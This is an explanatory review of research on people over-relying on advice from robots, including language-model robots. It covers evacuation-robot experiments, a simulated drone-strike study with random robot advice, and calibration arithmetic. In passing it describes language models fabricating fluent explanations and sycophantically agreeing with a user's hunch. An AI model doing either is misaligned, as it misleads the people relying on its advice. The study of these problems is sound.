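# Over-reliance on robots that advise through large language models, and how to calibrate human trust in them

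## Trust, reliance and what a language model changes in a robot that gives advice

Robotic decision support is advice that a robot, or software that reads a robot's sensors and plans, gives to a person who makes the final choice. It belongs to an older family of decision support systems. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) traces these back to tools of the 1970s that gathered and displayed information for jobs such as allocating military housing. By the 2000s designers were building systems that recommended a decision. Engineers now add large language models to robots, so the robot can give its recommendation in conversation. A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Developers usually don't train these models for a single task, and the models will answer questions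 on almost any subject, including those where they are unreliable. Researchers want to know whether fluent, sociable speech leads people to follow a robot's advice more often than its accuracy warrants, and what might bring people's trust into line with the robot's reliability.

In a search for a missing hiker, for example, a volunteer with a headset might walk a hillside while a drone with a thermal camera flies overhead. The drone's planning software divides a map of the area into squares, estimates the probability that the hiker is in each one, and lowers that probability once the camera has covered the square. Every few minutes, a voice in the headset recommends where to look next, such as a gully east of the stream. The volunteer can go to the gully or search the ridge she already had in mind.

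Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe the cycle that such advice usually follows. Input arrives from the environment, the system suggests an action that may be wrong, the person decides, and feedback from the environment helps the person learn when to trust the system. On a hillside, the volunteer gets little useful feedback. If the gully is empty, she still does not know whether the ridge would have been better, and she may not find out until the next day. Many laboratory studies provide ground-truth feedback, in which the researcher tells participants the right answer after each decision.

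Designers leave the final choice with a person partly so that someone can catch the machine's errors, but this safeguard can fail. Cohen and colleagues recall that US military personnel did not veto automated engagements by the Patriot missile system that killed British and American pilots. One cause they list for such failures is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

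### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Research on automation mostly distinguishes trust from reliance, though everyday speech treats them as the same. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review usually cited for this distinction, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does, which in the hillside example means walking to the gully or staying on the ridge.

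Lee and See take the separation from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in whose framework beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, the effort of using the system, perceived risk and the person's confidence in their own ability combine with trust to shape the intention, and a shortage of time can then prevent the person from acting on it. A volunteer who trusts the drone may still skip the gully because it is a forty-minute climb, while another who is exhausted and out of ideas may go there despite trusting the drone very little.

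The terms for getting reliance wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and automation* (1997). They call over-reliance "misuse", the neglect of automation "disuse", and the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for its effect on the performance of the people around it "abuse". Here, over-reliance means following wrong advice or following an adviser more often than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice or following an adviser less often than that.

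Lee and See give examples of both over-reliance and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the target is. If the drone scans 1,000 squares of moorland, the hiker is in one of them, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of the empty squares, there will be about 20 false alarms and, at best, one true one. A volunteer who has walked to the first six and found no hiker has some reason to start ignoring the alarms, even though the detector is right about 98% of the empty squares.

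Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an adviser and how reliable the adviser is on the task. Confidence calibration is the match between the confidence an adviser states and how often it is right at that confidence. A person who has little trust in an unreliable robot has well-calibrated trust. Engineers overlook this when they treat higher trust as a mark of success, a habit that Sanneman and Shah (2020) object to in work on robots that explain themselves (*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*).

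Lee and See add two properties of trust that matter for a robot that talks. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When it is poor, a large change in what the machine can do barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a semi-autonomous car that has learned from a lot of motorway driving but little city driving. Its driver needs to trust it less in the city than on the motorway, and also needs an overall figure, such as miles between failures, as a starting point in places new to both car and driver.

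People base their trust in automation on different kinds of information, which Lee and See sort into performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A new adviser has no record of performance, so trust may start from a description of its purpose. Trust and reliance then affect each other in a loop. People mostly learn about automation by relying on it, so someone who distrusts a system early may never collect the evidence that would change their mind, and someone who trusts it a great deal may check it less and miss its faults. Some researchers have turned this loop into equations that a robot can use to estimate its teammate's trust. The loop has an extra weakness when a robot gives advice, because people hear every recommendation, including those they ignore, but hearing one does not tell them whether it was right.

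### Where the language model sits

A robot with a language model still has cameras, motors and control software that work without language. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes the model's main role as high-level planning, in which it turns a free-form instruction and a short summary of the robot's state into goals, multi-step plans, constraints or executable code for other parts of the system to carry out.

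Language models can also handle a robot's conversation. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that assembles objects alongside a person. Software transcribes what the person says, and a small language model, gpt-4.1-nano, identifies what the person intends and whether the remark contains a suggestion about the assembly. The conversation module weighs any suggestion against the robot's own target, the state of the workspace and the robot's running estimate of what the person is thinking. The robot may then update its memory of the interaction or revise its plan, and a text-to-speech engine reads out a reply.

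Robots often explain their actions by retrieving stored records. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) describes a design in which the robot logs its activity. When a user asks why it did something, software retrieves the relevant entries and a language model summarises them. The quality of the answer therefore depends on what the engineers chose to record and to pass to the model. If the volunteer asks why the drone recommended the gully over the ridge, and the log holds the final recommendation without the probabilities behind it, the model has no basis for an explanation but can still produce one.

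The advice that reaches the volunteer has passed through more than one component, and their errors combine. Suppose the planner picks the better of two areas nine times in ten, and the language model names the planner's choice correctly nine times in ten. The spoken advice is then right 82% of the time, whereas a test of the planner alone would show 90%. Both steps go right 81% of the time, and in another 1% the two errors cancel.

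### Fluent speech and uneven accuracy

A generalist model makes this harder for the listener because its fluency hardly varies from subject to subject, while its accuracy does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, and argue that users come to take polished language as a sign of reliability. They add that the range of subjects the models cover gives an illusion of universal competence. The drone might answer one question about the gully, drawing on a camera image and a probability map, and another about how long a person in wet clothes can survive overnight, for which it has no measurements. Lee and See's specificity would require the volunteer to trust the two answers differently, but the way they sound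 doesn't help her do so.

Ibrahim and colleagues base this argument on earlier studies, not an experiment of their own, and older evidence complicates it. Lee and See cite work by Nass and Moon in which people judged a television set that carried only one type of programme to have better content than a set that carried everything. On that finding, the label "generalist" ought to lower trust. Perhaps it does until the person has had a few good answers, but the evidence here does not settle it. Speech probably raises trust, since Lee and See note that people may attribute intentions to automation as it takes on human characteristics such as talking.

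The model's words may also not match the information in the robot's sensors or planner. Some of the clearest evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and instructions and produce both written reasoning and movement. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm that reached for the cream cheese although its written plan was to pick up a tin of soup. In their tests on familiar tasks, the written plans were always right, and most failures came from movements that did not carry them out. The mismatch was more common with unfamiliar objects, scenes or instructions. Their method samples several possible movements, simulates where each would lead, and executes the one whose outcome best fits the written plan. This raised task success by 8% even in familiar conditions.

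In Wu and colleagues' study, the words were good but the actions were bad. The driving model studied in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) could show the reverse. The paper distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the decision, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached it. If the model's text gives a fallen tree as the reason for a lane change, and that reasoning is faithful, then removing the tree from the image should make the car carry straight on. The researchers compared two versions of the model, one with further training to reduce errors in its planned path, on 200 driving scenes. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The further training frequently improved the planned path even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. The sample is modest, and the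 researchers call the link between reasoning and driving "inconclusive" rather than absent. Still, the reasoning would often have given a passenger little guidance about the driving.

Neither team studied advice to people, so their results apply to the drone only as a warning that a robot's text may not match the computation that moves it. A similar mismatch can occur when a separate language model explains an agent's behaviour from the outside. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), explanations contained far fewer invented details when the model received the path of decisions behind the behaviour. When it received a description based on the agent's states, it sometimes invented more than it did with no description of the behaviour, apparently because it made fewer assumptions when it had nothing to work from. The rate of invention did not correlate significantly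 with how well the model predicted the agent's next action, so an invented detail is weaker evidence of poor predictions than a listener might think.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a user study of such explanations, with a language model but no robot. Different groups saw different kinds of explanation, and no participant could verify the answers. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the fact made people more likely to accept the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. In Lee and See's terms, the explanations looked like information about process but did not help people tell good performance from bad. The volunteer on the hillside is in much the same position, since she cannot check the gully from where she stands.

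### The arithmetic of disagreement

A simple case gives a benchmark for how much the volunteer should defer to the robot. The hiker is in one of two places, and the volunteer and the robot each judge which. The volunteer is right with probability h and the robot with probability r. Their errors are independent, meaning that whether one is wrong has no bearing on whether the other is.

When they agree, the advice changes nothing. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The robot is right and the person wrong with probability r(1 − h); the person is right and the robot wrong with probability h(1 − r). So the probability that the robot is right, given that they disagree, is

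r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)].

Suppose the volunteer is right 70% of the time and the robot 80%. The robot alone is right in 24% of all cases and the volunteer alone in 14%, so they disagree in 38%. When they disagree, the robot is right 63% of the time (24/38). This is well below the 80% a person might expect, because their disagreements exclude the easy cases that both get right.

Now suppose the robot's accuracy falls to 60%, but its voice sounds the same as before. Perhaps fog has come in and the thermal camera is picking up warm rocks.

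| | Robot right 80% of the time | Robot right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is right when the two disagree | 63% | 39% |
| Accuracy if the person never switches | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the person always switches | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy if the person switches only when the robot is right | 94% | 88% |

Always switching to the drone's answer raises accuracy by ten points in clear weather but lowers it by ten in fog, so a volunteer who does not notice the change would do better without the drone. The bottom row shows the accuracy she would reach if she switched only when the drone was right. Even with the worse robot, this is well above her own accuracy, because a robot that is right 60% of the time still catches some of her mistakes. Most of the possible gain from advice comes from telling good recommendations from bad ones.

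The same arithmetic shows how much accuracy the volunteer can lose by always following a robot whose competence is uneven. Suppose the robot is right 80% of the time on where to search and 60% on some other two-way question, with equal numbers of each, and the volunteer is right 70% of the time on both. If she always switches to the robot's answer, she scores 70% overall, the same as she would alone. If she followed the robot only on where to search, she would score 75%. Following it selectively is harder when it sounds equally sure on both subjects.

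A person who cannot tell good advice from bad does best to follow the more accurate party every time, provided they know which party that is. Switching to the robot's answer at random in a share s of disagreements gives an accuracy of h + s(r − h), where h is the person's accuracy and r is the robot's. Here, switching in 63% of disagreements, to match how often the robot is right when the two disagree, gives an accuracy of about 76%, below the 80% from always switching.

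Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The volunteer may be looking at the same blurred image as the robot's software. Suppose both are wrong in 15% of cases, rather than the 6% that independence would imply. If the robot is still right 80% of the time and the volunteer 70%, they now disagree in only 20% of cases, the robot is right in 75% of those, and perfect discrimination gives 85% accuracy instead of 94%. Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, also breaks independence. If the volunteer mentions her hunch about the ridge and the model agrees because of it, their agreement is worth little as evidence. With more than two places to search, the formula needs another term, because the robot and the volunteer can disagree and both be wrong.

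### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire in which participants rate statements about the system on a scale. Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Sanneman and Shah, suggest that such a scale should measure above all whether users trust the system's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. Researchers can detect a change in trust by giving the questionnaire before and after an interaction, but they also need to know how accurate the system was to tell whether trust changed in the right direction.

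Reliance needs a record of choices. One measure, which Sanneman and Shah describe under the name compliance, counts the participant's decisions that match the robot's. Its weakness is that people match a robot without listening to it. In the worked example with the 80% robot, a volunteer who took her headset off would still agree with it in 62% of cases. (Human-factors researchers also use "compliance" more narrowly for acting on a system's recommendation, and keep "reliance" for leaving things alone when it signals no need to act, as Cohen and colleagues do.)

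The switch rate avoids the problem by having participants answer both before and after they see the robot's advice. It measures how often they adopt the robot's answer when it disagrees with their first one. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, so a careful study includes a comparison group that gets a second try without advice. Committing to an answer first may also make people less willing to take the advice than they would be on a hillside, where the recommendation often arrives before they have decided anything.

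Even when measured cleanly, a switch rate doesn't show whether people can tell right advice from wrong. One volunteer might switch at random in 63% of disagreements with the robot, while another switches in exactly the disagreements where the robot is right. Both have a switch rate of 63%, but the first ends up with 76% accuracy and the second with 94%. Studies can distinguish them only by reporting acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice separately. Either number alone is misleading, since someone who rejects all advice never accepts wrong advice.

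The trust people report in a system does not always match their behaviour. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) cites a study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise users' reported trust without a corresponding change in their behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed, who work on unmanned vehicles with remote human operators, conclude that designers should try to calibrate behaviour directly, because trust is hard to measure and people do not always rate it consistently. Sanneman and Shah also cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues, for the finding that trust affects reliance whatever the system's actual ability, and suggest that reliance could serve as a proxy for trust. They still recommend using a trust scale together with a behavioural measure, which seems safer because behaviour alone would not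 distinguish a volunteer who believes the drone from one who is too tired to question it.

It is risky to guess even the direction of the gap, as a result cited by Lee and See shows. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to sort people by their general complacency about automation, then had them monitor a system whose reliability stayed constant. People with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%.

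## The evacuation robot that people followed after it had failed

A volunteer who cannot check the drone's latest recommendation can still remember how it did an hour ago, and she should be more careful if it did badly. The best-known test of whether a robot's earlier mistakes make people more careful took place in an office building filled with artificial smoke. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people well or badly, then had the same robot direct them during what seemed to be a fire. The robot had no language model and gave directions by pointing.

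*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them college students. The researchers asked them to follow a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", but did not tell them to expect an emergency. A hidden researcher drove the robot. It led some participants straight to a conference room. With others, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before it found the right one. The participants then closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.

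Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. All 26 participants in the main experiment, 13 for each kind of tour, followed the robot.

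The researchers had expected the bad tour to make people less willing to follow the robot. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) treats the risk of following a robot as the loss a person would suffer if it failed them, multiplied by the probability that it will. A bad tour should raise that probability, and in a fire the loss is large. The model therefore predicts that people who had watched the robot wander around the wrong room would go back the way they came.

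### Sixteen more people

The team then tested the remaining 16 volunteers with robots that performed worse. For several of them, the robot stopped moving during the tour and an experimenter said that it had broken down. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list three new conditions: a broken robot, an immobilised robot (five people) and a robot that gave incorrect guidance (six people), which leaves five people for the broken robot. The incorrect guidance sent people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way in.

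Gizmodo reported that two of those six squeezed past the furniture into the dark room, two stood with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again. For the whole study, Robinette gave totals to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016): 37 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three took the marked exit. By subtraction, nine of the ten people with a broken or immobilised robot followed it. (Wagner and his co-authors later gave a count that differs from Robinette's by one person.)

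Thirteen people are enough to rule out a large effect of the bad tour. If the tour had deterred half the people, the chance of all 13 still following the robot would have been about 1 in 8,000. If it had deterred one in five, the chance would have been about 1 in 18, so the experiment could have missed an effect of that size. We can conclude much less from the groups of five and six. Two of six people entered the dark room, and the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 4% to 78%.

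The evidence that the 26 over-relied on the robot is also weaker than the headlines suggested. The robot pointed them to a real exit, and its only plainly bad advice was to enter the dark room. The smoke was in the corridor they had come in by, so they might have avoided that corridor anyway. Gizmodo noted that they may have assumed someone had programmed the robot to choose the best way out. No comparison group faced the smoke without a robot, and nobody chose a route before seeing the robot point, so the study cannot give a switch rate. However, Wagner's slides cite evidence that evacuees tend to leave through the door they entered by, which suggests that the robot did change where people went.

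### Why they followed

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. Wagner also told the Georgia Tech Research Institute that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they really do. But the robot's label may have been enough to make people follow it. A machine marked as an emergency guide looks like part of the building's safety equipment, and people rarely ask how reliable equipment such as an exit sign has been.

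Participants may also have felt safe because they were in an experiment. Wagner and colleagues report that several dismissed the danger for this reason, while others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Scores on the realism questionnaire were low, but people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic.

Many participants hardly noticed the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues hold that trust requires a person to see an alternative, and someone who missed the other exit did not choose between two routes. When asked, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this from having just followed it. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about reliance than about trust.

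The experiment cannot separate most of these explanations, because the researchers varied only the robot's earlier performance, its condition and where it pointed. Every participant met a labelled robot, during an alarm, in a university study. The results count against the explanation that people missed the robot's mistakes, since most said they had noticed them. To test the others, researchers would need to put an unlabelled robot or a plain arrow in the same spot, run a version without an alarm, and include people who did not know they were in a study.

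Booth and colleagues met the last of these conditions in a 2017 study that Wagner and colleagues describe. A robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time. Individuals did so about 80% of the time when the robot was disguised as a food-delivery machine. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in. So people will defer to a robot even when there is no alarm and they don't know they are in an experiment. But holding a door open is a favour, and the passers-by had no reason to think the robot had information they lacked.

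The case for time pressure as an explanation rests mostly on research from outside robotics. Wagner and colleagues cite findings that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions, perhaps because of stress hormones. But *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, by Nayyar and Wagner, cites work by Kuligowski that describes panic as rare and says people tend to form orderly crowds and follow them. The 2016 experiment did not isolate the effect of time pressure, which would have required changing the deadline while keeping everything else the same.

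### On a screen, people stopped following

The same group's online studies come a little closer to such a test. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had them find their way out of a virtual maze twice. Before each round, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. In the first round, the robot led them straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

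One version of the experiment offered a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. The other announced an emergency and gave participants 60 seconds to get out and "survive". After the robot failed in the bonus version, 42 of 60 people chose it again, some out of curiosity or because they thought poor help was better than none. In the emergency version, 31 of 60 did. The type of failure, a detour or a complete stop, made no significant difference.

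The emergency also made people warier in the first round, when 70% chose the robot, compared with 85% in the bonus version. If urgency alone made people defer to machines, more people should have chosen the robot in the emergency. But this is only weak evidence against time pressure as a cause of what happened in the building, because both versions had a timer and the death of a character on a screen is a mild threat.

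Nayyar and Wagner's simulation was closer to the physical experiment. A robot guided 480 online participants to a virtual meeting room, either directly or by an obviously roundabout route. They then had 40 seconds to find an exit in an emergency. In some conditions, a crowd of animated figures ran the opposite way. The table includes the conditions in which the robot led people out.

| Experiment | Followed after good guidance | Followed after bad guidance |
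|---|---|---|
| *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, real building | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Robinette and colleagues, maze with a bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Robinette and colleagues, maze with an emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| Nayyar and Wagner, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Nayyar and Wagner, crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |

The maze figures count only people who had used the robot in the first round. In Nayyar and Wagner's other conditions, robots stood still and each pointed people to the next one. Without a crowd, 27% of people followed these robots after a good tour and 19% after a bad one, but almost nobody followed them when there was a crowd. The robot in the real building also gave directions by pointing, and all 26 people in the main experiment followed it.

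From the maze results alone, one would have expected about half the people in the smoke to abandon a robot that had failed. Realism may not explain the whole gap, because the experiments differed in other ways too. Before each round, the maze participants had to say whether they wanted the robot, and the instructions in the emergency version had warned them that people with a bad guide typically did not survive. The robot was also offering to repeat the task it had just failed. In the building, nobody asked or warned the participants, and the robot had failed earlier on a tour, a failure they may not have thought relevant to a fire.

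The robot's physical presence (its embodiment) may also have mattered. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over video.

Online studies are still useful for some questions. Wagner's group got consistent results with virtual, remote and physically present robots when they tested whether people could understand a robot's signals. But whether people will act on a signal they understand seems to depend much more on the setting. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) argues that evacuation simulations need support from experiments with real robots, since people behave differently under threat. The same caution applies to studies in which people read a language model's advice on a screen with little at stake.

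One of the group's online studies tested the effect of words by having the robot show participants a short prepared message after a bad tour of a virtual office, such as an apology or "I promise to be a better guide next time." Wagner's slides report that apologies and promises could repair trust, and that they worked better just before the emergency decision than straight after the mistake. The physical experiment could not have detected this effect, because everyone in the main groups was already following the robot.

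### Evacuation robots since 2016

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that the earlier work left many factors unexplored and calls physical evacuation experiments "daunting". It proposes using virtual reality to make the threat feel more real without filling a building with smoke. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a new physical experiment with 112 people. When the researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, about 95% of the participants followed a robot that offered to lead them, alone or in groups, to a more distant and less familiar exit.

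The size of the 2023 sample makes it hard to dismiss the high rate of following in 2016 as a fluke. But the 2023 conditions varied group size and robot design, so the result does not show how people treat a robot they have just seen fail. The evidence for that part of the 2016 finding still comes from a few dozen people at one university.

The research agenda *Overtrusting robots* (2021) looks beyond evacuations and argues that overtrust matters more once decision-making software has a body, because social robots work in settings their developers control little. It adds that human-like robots invite a different kind of trust than a robot arm in a car factory does. Conversation would presumably make a robot seem more human-like, though people followed the 2016 robot when it had only wheels, lights and a pair of arms.

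Researchers disagree about what designers should do. Robinette told R&D World that robots need to recognise their own errors and tell people when not to trust them. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust, legal liability and ethical concerns as reasons for robots to stop guiding evacuees and concentrate on keeping out of their way. That could suit a delivery robot that happens to be in the building when the alarm sounds, but not the search drone, which is there to give advice.

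In all these evacuations, following the robot could have been sensible, since a building's robot might know which exit is clear. Researchers later removed that possibility in simulated drone strikes by making the robot's advice random.

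## Random robot advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people play armed-drone operators with a robot partner. Wagner, from the evacuation studies, was a co-author. The drone flew over 12 destinations. At each one, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. A tick marked four of them as enemies, and a tilde marked the other four as civilian allies. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

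Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The robot then gave its own view, and they answered and rated their confidence again. After one more comment from the robot, they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Nobody told them whether they had been right. The robot agreed with the first answer in half of the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of whether that answer was correct.

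The robot introduced itself as a partner with software for this kind of image. It said that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were the participant's. In fact, it could not process images and had no language model. Software picked its remarks from a library of prepared sentences, such as "I still think these are allies", and could recognise little more than "yes" and "no" in reply.

To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does. They also explained that enemies left alive would harm civilians, so that refusing to fire would not be a safe choice. In interviews and questionnaires afterwards, participants said they had taken the task seriously.

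### What people did when the robot disagreed

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 undergraduates. The second involved 423 American adults recruited online and varied how humanlike the robot was.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First identification was right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept it when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed it when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
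| Reversed the decision about force when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The paper doesn't report how often people reversed right answers and how often they reversed wrong ones, but the figures for Experiment 1 allow an estimate if we assume that first answers were as accurate before a disagreement as they were overall. In 1,000 disagreements, 721 first answers would be right and 279 wrong. People would reverse 583 of them and end up with 538 right. That requires 383 reversals of right answers and 200 of wrong ones, since 721 − 383 + 200 = 538. On this estimate, people reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones.

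Participants could still partly tell their right answers from their wrong ones. If they had chosen at random which 583 answers to reverse, their accuracy would have been 46%. But about 66% of the answers they reversed (383 of 583) had been right, so most reversals introduced an error. Because the robot's disagreement carried no information, they would have done best never to switch, which would have left accuracy at 72%.

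For Experiment 2, the same calculation implies that people reversed 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones. This contradicts the paper's own statistical model, in which people were less likely to reverse a right answer than a wrong one. One of the published figures may be wrong, or the disagreement trials may have differed from the rest.

UC Merced's news release, *Study* (2024), makes the effect sound larger than it was. It says that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the paper's figure is a share of disagreements, and each person faced about six. The release also says that the accuracy of final choices fell to about 50%, which is true only of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Accuracy hardly changed in the other trials, so the students would have got about 63% right across all 12.

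In both experiments, the robot was less likely to persuade people to fire on a target they had first identified as civilian than to spare one they had first identified as an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to attack may therefore be less persuasive in real decisions than bad advice to hold back.

The robot also changed how confident people were in their answers. In Experiment 1, average confidence began at 55 out of 100. It rose by 16 points when the robot agreed and fell by about 9 when the robot disagreed and people kept their answer. The robot agreed and disagreed at random, so people became more confident without any new evidence. The rise is easy to overlook because it did not reduce accuracy in the experiment, but it might lead an operator to skip a further check.

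Participants who reversed their decisions had initially been less confident than those who did not (49 against 66), and reversing did not make them more confident. They seem to have gone along with the robot while still doubting that it was right.

### A robot in the room and a robot on the wall

In Experiment 1, 66 students sat two metres from RoboThespian, a 1.75-metre humanoid with moving arms and a face projected from inside its head. The other 69 saw an animated version of the same height on a screen. The two versions behaved identically, and the researchers found no difference in how much they influenced identifications, decisions to fire or confidence. However, the students rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent, at 4.09 out of 5 against 3.86 for the animated version.

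This result went against the researchers' prediction and a good deal of earlier work. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) describes the "embodiment hypothesis", that a physical body measurably changes how people perceive social interactions and behave in them. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen. In Bainbridge and colleagues' book-throwing experiment, however, people also readily greeted and cooperated with the robot over live video, so its physical presence did not matter for every request.

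Holbrook and colleagues suggest that their projected robot was already so humanlike that a body could add little. Alternatively, presence may matter more for requests than for information. It may be awkward to refuse a robot standing there waiting, whereas a person trying to remember a symbol mostly wants to know what the robot saw. A small study by Gombolay and colleagues had a similar result. *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics* reports that the 17 doctors and nurses in the study made no more errors with advice from a robot than from a computer, and trusted the two about equally, though they had a better attitude towards the robot.

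The null result is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval in Experiment 1 is consistent with physical presence cutting the robot's influence on the odds of a reversal to about a quarter, or more than tripling it. So the experiment casts some doubt on embodiment as the reason people followed the evacuation robot more readily in a real building than on a screen, but does not rule it out.

### Humanlike appearance and speech

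Experiment 2 compared three virtual robots. One was the animated humanoid from the first experiment, with its gestures and facial expressions (146 people). Another was a box-like machine with cameras, which used the same voice and remarks (139 people). The third looked like the second but showed its verdict in a text box and did not react to people's choices (138 people).

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 67.9% of cases with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking box and 65.1% with the text box. Both talking robots differed from the text box by a small but statistically significant amount. For decisions about force, the difference between the humanoid and the text box was borderline (p = 0.050), and the talking box did not differ significantly from the text box.

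The humanoid had no more effect than the box that spoke the same lines, so what little effect there was seems to have come from the speech. This is directly relevant to robots with language models, but the comparison probably understates how much speech can influence people. The text-box robot had also explained the task aloud at the start, and people rated it only slightly less humanlike than the others (2.30 out of 5, against 2.61 for the humanoid and 2.54 for the talking box). The remarks quoted in the paper also restate the robot's opinion without arguing for it, whereas a language model could have given reasons. Later experiments on friendly conversation test much richer speech.

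Holbrook and colleagues also expect appearance to matter more when the task is social, such as judging a stranger's intentions. People may think a machine with cameras is as well suited to classifying images as one with a face.

### Perceived intelligence

People's responses to the robot's advice were more clearly linked to how they rated the robot than to how it looked. In both experiments, those who thought it more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decision when it disagreed, and they gained more confidence when it agreed. In Experiment 2, people also rated ability at this task, giving the robot an average of 3.78 out of 5 and themselves 2.85. Yet they were right 65% of the time, while a robot that agrees and disagrees at random is right half the time.

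The researchers conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not just out of deference to it as an authority. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Participants rated the robot after the last trial, so someone who had reversed four answers on its advice had a reason to decide that it was clever. The evacuation researchers had the same suspicion about people who said they trusted the robot they had just followed. An experiment that gave different groups different descriptions of the robot's ability, at random and in advance, would separate the two explanations. (The main text also gives no reversal rates for high and low ratings, and the sign of some coefficients runs against the written description.)

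Research on other tasks has found similar patterns. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports on a study with real and computer-generated faces, in which people with a positive view of AI appeared more likely to be misled by it. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) is close to the drone task because it also tested memory. In its scenario, a family's healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to side with the robot and most often explained the conflict by saying the person had misremembered or overlooked something. Many followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference by someone else.

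### Could participants have known better?

Participants who reversed their decisions for a random adviser relied on it too much, but they were not necessarily foolish. Someone who thinks she is right 60% of the time and the robot is right 80% of the time should expect the robot to be right in 73% of their disagreements, so she should switch. Her mistake is overestimating the robot's accuracy, and the experiment gave her almost no way to correct that estimate.

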